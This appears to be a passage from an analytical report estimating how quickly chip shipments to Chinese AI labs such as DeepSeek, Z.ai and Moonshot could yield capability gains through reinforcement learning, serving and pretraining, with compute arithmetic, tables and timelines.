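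DeepSeek is the clearest example of a lab that could expand RL quickly if it received more chips. One unit of its sandbox system has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once on about 160 servers, and DeepSeek has several such units. If 16 H200s can serve 50 long requests to a model of V4-Pro's size, as estimated earlier, serving one rollout per sandbox in that unit would take about 120,000 H200s. The true number could be much lower, because many of those sandboxes may have been idle or used by smaller models. Still, DeepSeek could probably add tens of thousands of chips before it ran short of sandboxes.

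DeepSeek also has a large stock of environments. In a single week of early 2026, its sandboxes used more than 150,000 different task workspaces, about as many as the example run needs. The main uncertainty is how many of those tasks its newest model still fails. If it already passes most of them, DeepSeek would need harder ones first, though its environment-building agents could start building them immediately. DeepSeek would also need a site with enough power.

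Alibaba fits the description nearly as well, since its engineers have already fixed the environment failures that slowed its large production run. ByteDance has its own annotation teams and helped develop DAPO, and Xiaomi already runs RL with very large batches. These companies have evidently solved many of the problems that would delay a newcomer, but there is less public evidence about their supply of hard tasks.

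Smaller labs may run out of money before anything else. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, spent $183 million on research computing in the first half of 2025, and that MiniMax, also Chinese, spent $142 million in the first nine months. At $20,000 each, 10,000 H200s would cost $200 million, more than either company spent in those periods. Both companies raised money by going public in January 2026, so they may be able to afford more now.

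## What have developers done when computing power arrived or was cut off?

In the summer of 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai improved an existing model through post-training alone and released the result about two months after its predecessor. Z.ai attributed the improvement to its training tasks, although people expect new chips to produce this kind of quick gain. Z.ai's next release changed the model's design, and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has recently been looking for chips mainly to run its models. These cases are better evidence of what a shortage of chips does than of what a sudden supply would do.

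### GLM-5.3: more post-training on the same base

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, says on its project page for *GLM 5* that the model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and that it pretrained the model on 28.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Z.ai found RL inefficient at large scale, so it built its own asynchronous RL software, called slime. It says slime processes much more data in the same time, which lets it do post-training in smaller, more frequent rounds.

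The releases that followed fit this description. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about new models, wrote about GLM-5.2 on 17 June 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out in mid-August. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that both use the same base model and that Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training. GLM-5.3 scored 50 per cent higher than GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's internal coding test. It also scored highest among open models on two outside tests, Terminal-Bench 3.0 and Agents' Last Exam.

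Of the cases here, this is the closest to what a company with new chips would hope for, because the shared base rules out new pretraining as the cause of the gain. The size of the gain is harder to judge, because a 50 per cent rise could mean a score going from 20 to 30 or from 60 to 90, and Z.ai designed the test itself.

Post-training also includes more than RL, and Z.ai changed the tasks as well as the model. Z.ai said the new environments "look less like coding exercises and more like real units of expert work", as quoted by Constellation Research. They cover a wider range of engineers' and researchers' work. If the old tasks had become too easy, better ones could have raised the score without more compute. The length of the training run also can't be inferred from the two months between releases, since Z.ai may have started work on GLM-5.3 before it released GLM-5.2.

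### GLM-5.4: a change of design

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, four days after the new American rule on overseas data centres took effect. Z.ai's own account of the model differs from the obvious explanation, which is that it used RL to improve an existing model because it could not get the chips to pretrain a new one.

*즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026) reports that GLM-5.4 starts from February's GLM-5 base model. Z.ai converted that model into a looped transformer. In an ordinary language model, each token passes once through a stack of layers. In GLM-5.4, a token passes once through the first 26 layers, twice through the next 28 and once through the last 24, according to *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026). The second pass reuses the same weights, so the model does more computation per token without gaining parameters.

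Z.ai converted an existing model into a looped one because looped models trained from scratch tend to do worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget. After conversion, the numbers passing between layers grew with each pass, and the later layers received values unlike those in training. Z.ai added a gate that controls how much of the new result to keep for each token on each pass, then trained the model further so that the layers could adapt.

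The published evidence comes from a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Z.ai compared an ordinary version with a looped one that had the same number of parameters and used about 10 per cent more total training compute.

| Test | Ordinary version | Looped version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 19.2 | 30.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 47.6 | 56.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 40.3 | 47.7 |
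| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 50.2 | 53.5 |

Z.ai did not test an ordinary version with the same additional compute, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the loop. Still, 11 points in mathematics is a large gain for 10 per cent more compute. It came mostly from the idea of the loop, which a company could apply with or without new chips.

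The conversion also takes much less compute than training a new model. If it took 10 per cent of GLM-5's pretraining compute at full size too, it needed about 7 × 10²³ operations. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H200s could do that in two days and 10,000 H20s in about two weeks. The chips would need fast links, as in pretraining. So a company with a base model and a new shipment of chips has another quick option besides RL. However, Z.ai first had to find a conversion that worked, and it tested the design at four sizes, from 1 billion to 750 billion parameters.

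Running the looped model also takes more computation, because each token passes through 106 layers instead of 78, about 36 per cent more. In Z.ai's test, the looped version's answers were 2 to 15 per cent shorter. If the full-size model behaved the same way, each answer would still take roughly 15 to 35 per cent more computation. GLM-5.4 is therefore partly a way to use more compute at inference.

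Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but it has published no benchmark scores for the full-size model. The closest substitute is a chart in its documentation comparing GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.3. Maier reports that the new model won 51.1 per cent of comparisons, lost 23.1 per cent and tied the rest. The chart doesn't show which tasks Z.ai used, how many there were or who judged them. In an informal test, Willison found the two models' drawings of a pelican on a bicycle similar in quality (Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*).

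RL may have contributed to GLM-5.4, but Z.ai has not said how much. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that the new model can also process images and is better at coding, and these improvements probably required post-training of their own. Z.ai told users that the model tends to think for a very long time, and that long thinking keeps improving its results because the model reconsiders and corrects itself (罗 (2026), in *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*). This may be a sign of RL, since DeepSeek's R1 also wrote much longer answers as its RL continued, but fine-tuning on long answers from another model could have the same effect.

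### GLM-5.5 and the supply of other companies' answers

Z.ai had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the model has about 3 trillion parameters and is behind schedule. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but one of these people said the new American rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

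A model four times the size of GLM-5 would almost certainly need new pretraining. With the same proportion of active parameters as GLM-5, it would have about 160 billion of them. If Z.ai also used the same number of tokens, pretraining would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or 80 days on 10,000 H200s at 40 per cent of peak speed. On the same assumptions, converting GLM-5 into a looped model would take two days. A company short of chips would therefore probably have an updated model ready before a new one.

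But the rule cannot explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because it had been in force for only a few days and gives existing data centres until February to comply. The Business Times' source partly blamed the delay on safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced against **distillation**, in which a developer collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek does this with its own specialist models, and Chinese developers have also done it with American models.

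Distillation is cheap compared with chips. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $150,000 at $15 per million tokens, which is close to what American developers charge. That is less than the price of eight H200s. The answers may also come from a better model than the developer's own, so the developer's model can learn solutions from them that it would rarely or never find in its own rollouts.

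This makes distillation a serious alternative explanation for a sudden gain. Like RL, it can improve a finished base model within weeks. A developer that did both would call the whole process post-training, and outsiders could not easily tell them apart. For example, Willison noticed that the style of the GLM drawings changed sharply between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and that the newer ones look more like those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Training on those companies' answers could have caused the change, but so could many other changes to the training data, and Willison does not claim that distillation was the cause.

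If distillation becomes harder, inference chips may matter more to Chinese developers. A company that can no longer collect another model's answers has to generate and check training data with its own model, on its own chips. This takes more computation, and the resulting examples are probably less useful.

### Moonshot's search for chips

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves about six months between major releases. According to The Business Times' sources, it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Moonshot still had some overseas access when the sources described this forecast.

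The forecast gives a rough idea of how much Moonshot depends on chips abroad. If computing power limited the speed of all Moonshot's work, losing half of that power would double the six-month interval. If Moonshot spends two of those months on work that more chips would not speed up, such as collecting data and safety testing, the interval would double only if it lost 60 per cent of its computing power, because the other four months of work would then take ten.

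An inflow of computing power would have a smaller effect than a cut-off. In the same example, doubling Moonshot's computing power would shorten the interval from six months to four, and a tenfold increase only to 2.4. Evidence that a cut-off would badly slow a company is therefore weaker evidence that a shipment would speed it up. The forecast also covers everything that goes into a major release, including pretraining, so it does not show how quickly Moonshot could improve an existing model with RL.

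Moonshot's recent talks about leasing chips suggest that its most pressing need was to run its models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, citing CNBC, reports that in early November 2026 Moonshot was negotiating with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips for inference, and was also interested in training capacity. By the earlier estimate for a model of V4-Pro's size, 8,000 H200s could work on about 25,000 long requests at once. Moonshot wanted chips of the newer Blackwell generation, which could handle more.

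A lease for inference can still help with training. If Moonshot now serves users on chips that are good for training, it could serve them from Europe instead and use the freed chips for RL or pretraining. It could also generate rollouts in Europe, though CNBC's report does not mention this.

Moonshot also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot abandoned the deal in the week that Washington announced the new rule. The Business Times gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour in late November for a B300, one of the strongest Blackwell chips. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, or roughly 21 million chip-hours. That is about 200 times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero's RL, and each B300 is much faster than DeepSeek's H800s.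 Even a tenth of this time would have been enough for a large RL run.

A third deal is in dispute. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes financing documents, first reported by Bloomberg, for the rental of 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The documents date the deal to August and put its value at $64.8 million, about four and a half times the going US rate. The servers belong to a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

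Moonshot says that the documents are inaccurate, that it has no business relationship with the owner, and that it neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Moonshot's name no longer appeared in the records after Bloomberg asked about them. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, too few to matter much to a leading developer. If the documents are right, the price is more informative, because a customer would pay so much only if it had few other ways to get good chips.

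### What went into Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and it quickly became known as one of China's strongest models. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of building it with restricted chips and American models. Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes him as saying that Moonshot had bought servers containing GB300s, another Blackwell chip, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model.

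If the accusation is true, the chips could have contributed to any stage of K3's training, from pretraining to RL. The word "likely" shows that Kratsios was inferring what Moonshot used them for. Distillation from Fable could have affected only the end of training, because Moonshot must have finished most of K3's pretraining by the time Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. Unless Moonshot got access before the launch, it had at most about seven weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them.

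If Kratsios is right about Fable, K3 shows how fast post-training can add capability when another company's model supplies the examples. If he is right only about the chips, the case is weak evidence about the H20, because a GB300 is a far stronger chip and well suited to pretraining. Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded that the United States should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it, a policy argument that does not settle how Moonshot trained K3.

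### Matching a shipment to a model

No dated delivery of H20s or H200s coincides with any of these releases. The closest claims concern two older models, DeepSeek's R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. But the published compute figure for R1-Zero's RL is in H800-hours, and the circumstantial evidence that Tencent used H20s doesn't include a delivery date to compare with the model's progress.

Even with a delivery date, an outsider would need to know how many chips the company already had to judge the effect of the new ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips into China, and many companies rent more abroad. If a company openly owns 20,000 good chips and receives 10,000 more, its computing power seems to have grown by half. But if it can also use 80,000 undisclosed chips, the real increase is 10 per cent, and a large improvement in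 capability soon afterwards probably has another cause.

Better methods can easily cause an improvement that seems to come from new chips. An observer who knew that Z.ai had just received a shipment, but not that it had looped its model's layers, might have credited the chips with the whole improvement in GLM-5.4. Someone who didn't know about GLM-5.3's new tasks could make the same mistake.

ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s in August 2026. These deliveries offer a better chance of a clear answer because their date and approximate size are known. Linking a later model to the chips would require the company to disclose how it used them and how much RL it did on which base model. An independent tester would then have to compare the new model with an earlier one built on the same base, with the same software and the same limit on thinking. Even then, it would be hard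 to credit a gain to the chips if the company had also changed its training tasks or used answers from another model.

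## How soon and how abruptly would a large shipment show in capability?

A lab that received 100,000 H20 chips could probably serve more users within two to five weeks. Gains from reinforcement learning (RL) would take about two to four months to appear, and would be large only if the lab had done little RL before. These estimates come from one worked example, in which the lab's existing model is DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

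### What the chips can do

A shipment of 100,000 H20s equals about 15,000 H800s in peak arithmetic and about 119,000 in memory bandwidth. Its value for RL lies somewhere between these two numbers, and measured speeds help narrow the range.

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that an H20 handling 32 requests at once generates about 760 tokens a second with 4,000-token inputs and 695 with 64,000-token inputs. Those chips had 141 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 96. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar speeds for DeepSeek's R1 on the 96-gigabyte version at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company: 675 tokens a second with 32 requests per chip and 714 with 48. The example therefore assumes 700 tokens a second per chip.

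Both systems used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. For a single request on two servers, this raised V4-Pro's speed from 38 to 172 tokens a second. During RL the large model keeps changing, so the draft model's guesses may get worse and slow generation.

Comparing the chips by memory bandwidth greatly overstates what H20s can do with a large model. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second from a server with eight H100s, or nearly 2,800 per chip. At those speeds, 100,000 H20s generate as much text as about 25,000 H100s. This ratio is rough because the tests used different input lengths and software, but it is far from the near-equality that Yan and colleagues found with models of up to 14 billion parameters. Larger batches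 would probably not close the gap, since Zhang and colleagues found that the H20 gained less from them as both computation and communication reached their limits.

### Dividing the chips between rollouts and the learner

If all 100,000 H20s generate rollouts, they produce 70 million tokens a second. The learner needs six operations per active parameter for each token, or 294 billion operations for a model with 49 billion active parameters. It must therefore perform about 2.06 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An H800 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, a reasonable assumption, performs about 396 trillion. The learner would need about 52,000 H800s, and a lab with that many to spare would have little reason to wait for H20s.

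If the lab has only H20s, most of them have to train, because an H20 can generate 700 tokens a second but can train on only about 201 at 40 per cent of its peak. Training keeps up with generation when about 22,300 chips generate and 77,700 train, and the run then processes 15.6 million tokens a second. The table shows how this split changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | H800s needed if every H20 generates | Share generating if the lab has only H20s |
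|---|---|---|
| Main example | 52,000 | 22% |
| 32 billion active parameters and 1,000 tokens a second | 48,500 | 24% |
| Learner runs at 20% of peak | 104,000 | 13% |
| Learner uses 8-bit arithmetic | 26,000 | 37% |
| Learner discards half the rollouts | 26,000 | 37% |
| Half the rollouts are waiting for tools | 41,500 | 26% |
| Half are waiting, and the learner discards half | 20,800 | 42% |

People often recommend H20s for RL because rollout chips don't need fast links to one another. In the main example, less than a quarter of the shipment generates rollouts. The rest runs the learner and needs the same kind of network as a pretraining cluster.

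Slow agent tasks increase the number of rollout chips a lab needs to keep the learner supplied. A rollout that is waiting for a test to finish still takes up memory, so the chip has fewer active rollouts to work on. In LMSYS's measurements with 32,000-token inputs, cutting active requests from 32 to 16 reduced a chip's output from 723 to 559 tokens a second.

Discarded rollouts have a stronger effect because they take chip time to generate but add no work for the learner. They include groups in which every attempt got the same score and, in Gao and colleagues' system, rollouts that have become too old.

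Reading barely changes the best share for generation. In the earlier coding example, the agent writes 8,000 tokens and reads 32,000 over 40 turns. V4-Pro reads about 830 tokens a second per H20 at this length, barely faster than it writes, so a rollout takes about 50 seconds of chip time. But the learner also has to process everything the agent read, which takes about 199 seconds. The best share for generation is therefore about 20 per cent.

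If the software loses the KV cache between turns, however, the model reprocesses its whole history 40 times, while the learner still processes it only once. A rollout then takes about 990 seconds, and five sixths of the chips should be generating rollouts. A lab that underestimated this problem would assign too many chips to the learner and leave many of them idle.

Yan and colleagues deliberately make generation slower than learning, because when the learner is slower, rollout chips reach the staleness limit and have to stop. On their H800 cluster, dividing the chips carefully made runs 1.57 to 1.68 times as fast as dividing them uniformly, so a lab could lose much of a shipment's value through poor planning.

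If a lab already had 10,000 H800s and used them as the learner, it would need only about 19,000 H20s to generate rollouts and could use the other 81,000 to serve customers. For the fastest possible RL, it could instead split those 81,000 H20s between learning and generating rollouts, which would make RL about 1.7 times as fast as with H20s alone.

### What a month of RL amounts to

The chips in the main example process 15.6 million tokens a second, or about 40 trillion in 30 days. Generating and training on that many tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 1.6 times the roughly 9.7 × 10²⁴ used to pretrain V4-Pro. In less than seven hours, the chips could provide as much arithmetic capacity as the 100,000 H800-hours used for R1-Zero's entire RL run.

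A single run could not use this much capacity efficiently. With 32 rollouts on each of 22,300 chips, about 714,000 are in progress at once. Each generates about 22 tokens a second, so a 30,000-token rollout takes 23 minutes. If each update uses 25,088 rollouts, as in Xiaomi's large runs, the learner completes an update every 48 seconds, or about 28 updates in the time it takes to generate one rollout.

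That is well outside the range developers have found works best. Khatri and colleagues tried several limits on how many updates the learner could get ahead, and a limit of eight worked best. Gao and colleagues use a limit of one. Raising the limit to as high as six sped up their training steps by a factor of at most 1.22, and even a limit of two slowed the final progress toward their target score. To stay within eight updates, the lab in the example would need batches of about 89,000 rollouts, which would slow its early progress.

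The lab could also divide the chips among several runs. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* already suits this, because it trains a separate specialist for each field. Each of ten specialist runs with 10,000 H20s would make an update every eight minutes and could finish 1,000 updates in under six days. A typical rollout would be only about three updates old. Each learner would need about 7,800 connected chips instead of 77,700, so its network would be much easier to build.

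To combine the specialists, DeepSeek has a single model generate its own answers and trains it towards the tokens to which the specialists assign higher probability. This stage also needs a lot of generation, so the rollout chips would remain useful.

Unusually long rollouts would still slow the runs down. In Alibaba's production run, which Gao and colleagues describe, the longest response in each step was more than five times the average length, and the longest step took 1.5 hours. If every step took that long, 1,000 updates would take two months. Extra chips would help only if the lab gave each chip fewer requests, which may be worthwhile for the longest rollouts. A 150,000-token rollout takes almost two hours at 22 tokens a second, but only about 15 minutes alone on a pair of servers at the speeds LMSYS measured.

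The supply of tasks would limit the lab even sooner. Suppose it had 150,000 tasks, about as many as DeepSeek's sandboxes used in one week, and used each one ten times, with 16 attempts of 30,000 tokens per use. The H20s would get through all of them in 13 hours. Keeping the chips busy for a month at this rate would take about 8.4 million tasks. At $1,000 each, those would cost $8.4 billion, compared with about $1.2 billion for the H20s at 2025 prices.

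Harder tasks would keep the chips busy for longer. With 64 attempts per task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, the same 150,000 tasks would occupy the chips for a week. But the supply of useful tasks shrinks as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues got a higher final score by permanently dropping problems once the model succeeded in at least 90 per cent of its attempts at them.

The month's total is therefore an upper limit on how much RL the shipment could support. A real lab would probably do much less, and could use the remaining chips to serve customers, generate data or run experiments.

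### The same chips at two labs

The effect of this computation depends on how much RL the lab has already done. Suppose two labs have the same base model and training tasks, but one has used 3.75 per cent as much computation for RL as for pretraining, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, and the other has used 100 per cent, as xAI's chart suggests it did for Grok 4.

The table uses the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, with scores rising from 0.30 towards 0.70 and a steepness of 1. It assumes that a model makes half its gain by the time RL compute reaches 10 per cent of pretraining compute. Nobody has published that midpoint for a large coding agent, so the scores illustrate the mechanism rather than predict a result.

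| Days of RL at full speed | Lab with little earlier RL | Lab with much earlier RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The first lab gains 0.27 in a month, about four fifths of it in the first week. The second gains about 0.02. Even if delays and discarded work cut the speed to a third, the first lab still makes a large gain in a short time, reaching 0.62 in three weeks.

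The two labs differ more on a steeper curve. With a steepness of 2, the first lab goes from 0.35 to 0.68 in a week, while the second gains less than 0.01 even in a month. With a steepness of 0.3, which OpenAI's results roughly imply, the first lab goes from 0.47 to 0.58 in a month and the second from 0.57 to 0.59. On that curve, even a lab that has done little RL would improve only modestly.

The second lab could move off the flat part of its curve by adding new kinds of tasks, since its ceiling applies only to the tasks it has been using. Its progress would then depend mainly on how quickly it could build and check the new tasks.

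### Three timelines from delivery

The estimates below assume the lab already has a building with enough power and cooling. Each range is a judgement based on the examples that follow, because labs rarely publish a full schedule.

| Step | Serving the existing model | RL on the existing model | New pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the chips | 2–4 weeks | 2–4 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| Preparing software and trial runs | up to 1 week | 2–4 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
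| Main training run | none | 1–4 weeks | 4–12 weeks |
| Later training, testing and release | none | 2–4 weeks | 6–12 weeks |
| Total | 2–5 weeks | 7–16 weeks | 18–40 weeks |

Serving can start before all the chips are ready. At Ant Group, Zhang and colleagues use 16 H20s to generate R1's answers and another 16 to read the requests, so a lab could add capacity 32 chips at a time. With all 100,000 chips split evenly between the two jobs, the lab could work on 2.4 million requests at once and generate about 3 trillion tokens a day. Much of the software for running DeepSeek's models on H20s already exists.

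In LMSYS's measurements of V4-Pro, sixteen of the larger-memory H20s can handle 512 requests with 64,000-token inputs, but only 32 with million-token inputs. This suggests that long-running agents would use up the new capacity much sooner than ordinary conversations would.

The estimate of one to four weeks for the main RL run fits the published examples. Alibaba's production run, Olmo 3's post-training and INTELLECT-2's RL each took between one and two weeks. INTELLECT-3 took two months, but that also included fine-tuning and preliminary experiments. A lab that had tested its method on older chips could skip most of the trial runs and might release a better model five or six weeks after delivery. A lab attempting its first large run could easily take longer than 16 weeks.

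New pretraining takes longer, though it doesn't need far more arithmetic. If all 100,000 H20s worked as one cluster at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could repeat V4-Pro's pretraining in 19 days. In practice it would probably take longer, because Yan and colleagues found that training across many H20s is inefficient. A lab would also want a better model than its old one. A model with twice the active parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, would take about 11 weeks, followed by post-training.

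The total of four to nine months fits Moonshot's usual six months or so between major releases. A lab could start the new pretraining and the RL at the same time, but both would need the same chips. The all-H20 RL run uses most of the shipment for its learner, so a lab that ran RL first might delay its next base model.

### What people outside the lab would see

In the first month or two, the lab could expand access to its existing model by raising usage limits, cutting prices or letting ordinary users choose a high effort setting. Independent testers who had already run the model at high effort would find little change in its capability.

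The first gains from RL would probably appear two to four months after delivery, mainly in mathematics, coding and other work that software can check. A lab can generate millions of attempts at these tasks without paying people to score each one. The model might improve much less at writing or giving advice. Anyone judging the shipment's effect from a single coding test would then overestimate the model's general progress.

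Progress would slow again if the lab kept training the same model on the same tasks. In the table above, a lab with little earlier RL gains 0.21 in its first week at full speed but only about 0.05 over the next three weeks. Its second update after the shipment could therefore be disappointing, despite using three times as much computation as the first.

A new base model could start another rise in capability, because stronger base models gain more from RL, as Shen and colleagues found in chess. The lab could also reuse the tasks and software from its first round of RL, so the new model might improve quickly after pretraining.

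People outside the lab would see these gains only when it released a model, so six weeks of steady progress would look like one jump. But labs regularly release better models without a sudden delivery of chips, so the jump would stand out only if it were larger or earlier than usual.

### The case for an abrupt change

The best argument for an abrupt change is that the shipment is much larger than the first big gain requires. Suppose the lab with little earlier RL trains at only a tenth of full speed, because it discards rollouts, waits for slow tools and uses many chips to serve customers. After a month it has still done the equivalent of three days at full speed, and its score has risen from 0.41 to 0.57. Serious inefficiency would therefore make the jump smaller but not prevent it.

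A lab with idle H800s, many working environments and a tested training system could avoid much of that inefficiency. DeepSeek may nearly meet these conditions, if its newest model still fails enough of the training tasks. One large delivery could then produce a visibly better model in about two months.

A shipment of H200s would strengthen the case. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a peak of 2,965 tokens a second per chip, close to the H100 figure. If an H200 generates text with V4-Pro four times as fast as an H20 and trains 6.7 times as fast, a balanced cluster of 100,000 H200s would run RL about 5.8 times as fast as the same number of H20s. The lab would still need enough tasks and time to use that speed, but it could choose a much smaller learner and use the rest of the chips for other work.

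### The case for a gradual change

One reason to expect a gradual change is that a lab that can run RL on 100,000 chips has probably been running it on thousands already. It would therefore have used up some of the easy gains, and the new chips would increase its capacity less than you would expect from their number. A lab with 20,000 H800s would roughly double its RL speed by adding 100,000 H20s. Doubling the total RL compute of a run raises the score in the example by at most 0.07.

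A lab that has done little RL has more room to improve, but if it lacks good tasks or experienced engineers, the chips will arrive months before it can use them well. The labs with room to improve therefore tend not to be the ones that are ready to train, and a jump in capability requires both.

Deliveries also tend to reach many buyers over many months. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, or roughly 83,000 a month. They describe a Chinese industry divided among dozens of developers, which also use much of their computing power to serve customers. At that rate, 100,000 chips are a little more than a month's supply for the whole country, and one lab would rarely receive them all at once.

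The table uses the same curve to show how such changes would affect the lab that had done little RL before. It assumes that the chips the lab assigns to RL run at full speed.

| How the lab receives or uses the chips | Score after one month | Score after two months |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 at once, all for RL | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All at once, but customers use three quarters | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 arriving at the start of each month | 0.57 | 0.64 |
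| A single delivery of 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Even the smallest delivery in the table produces a large gain within two months. Staggering deliveries and sharing the chips with customers would make the rise less steep, but could not make it gradual for a lab that was ready to train and had done very little RL. The case for a gradual rise is much stronger for labs that already do a lot of RL, and leading developers have been using more of it with each generation of models.
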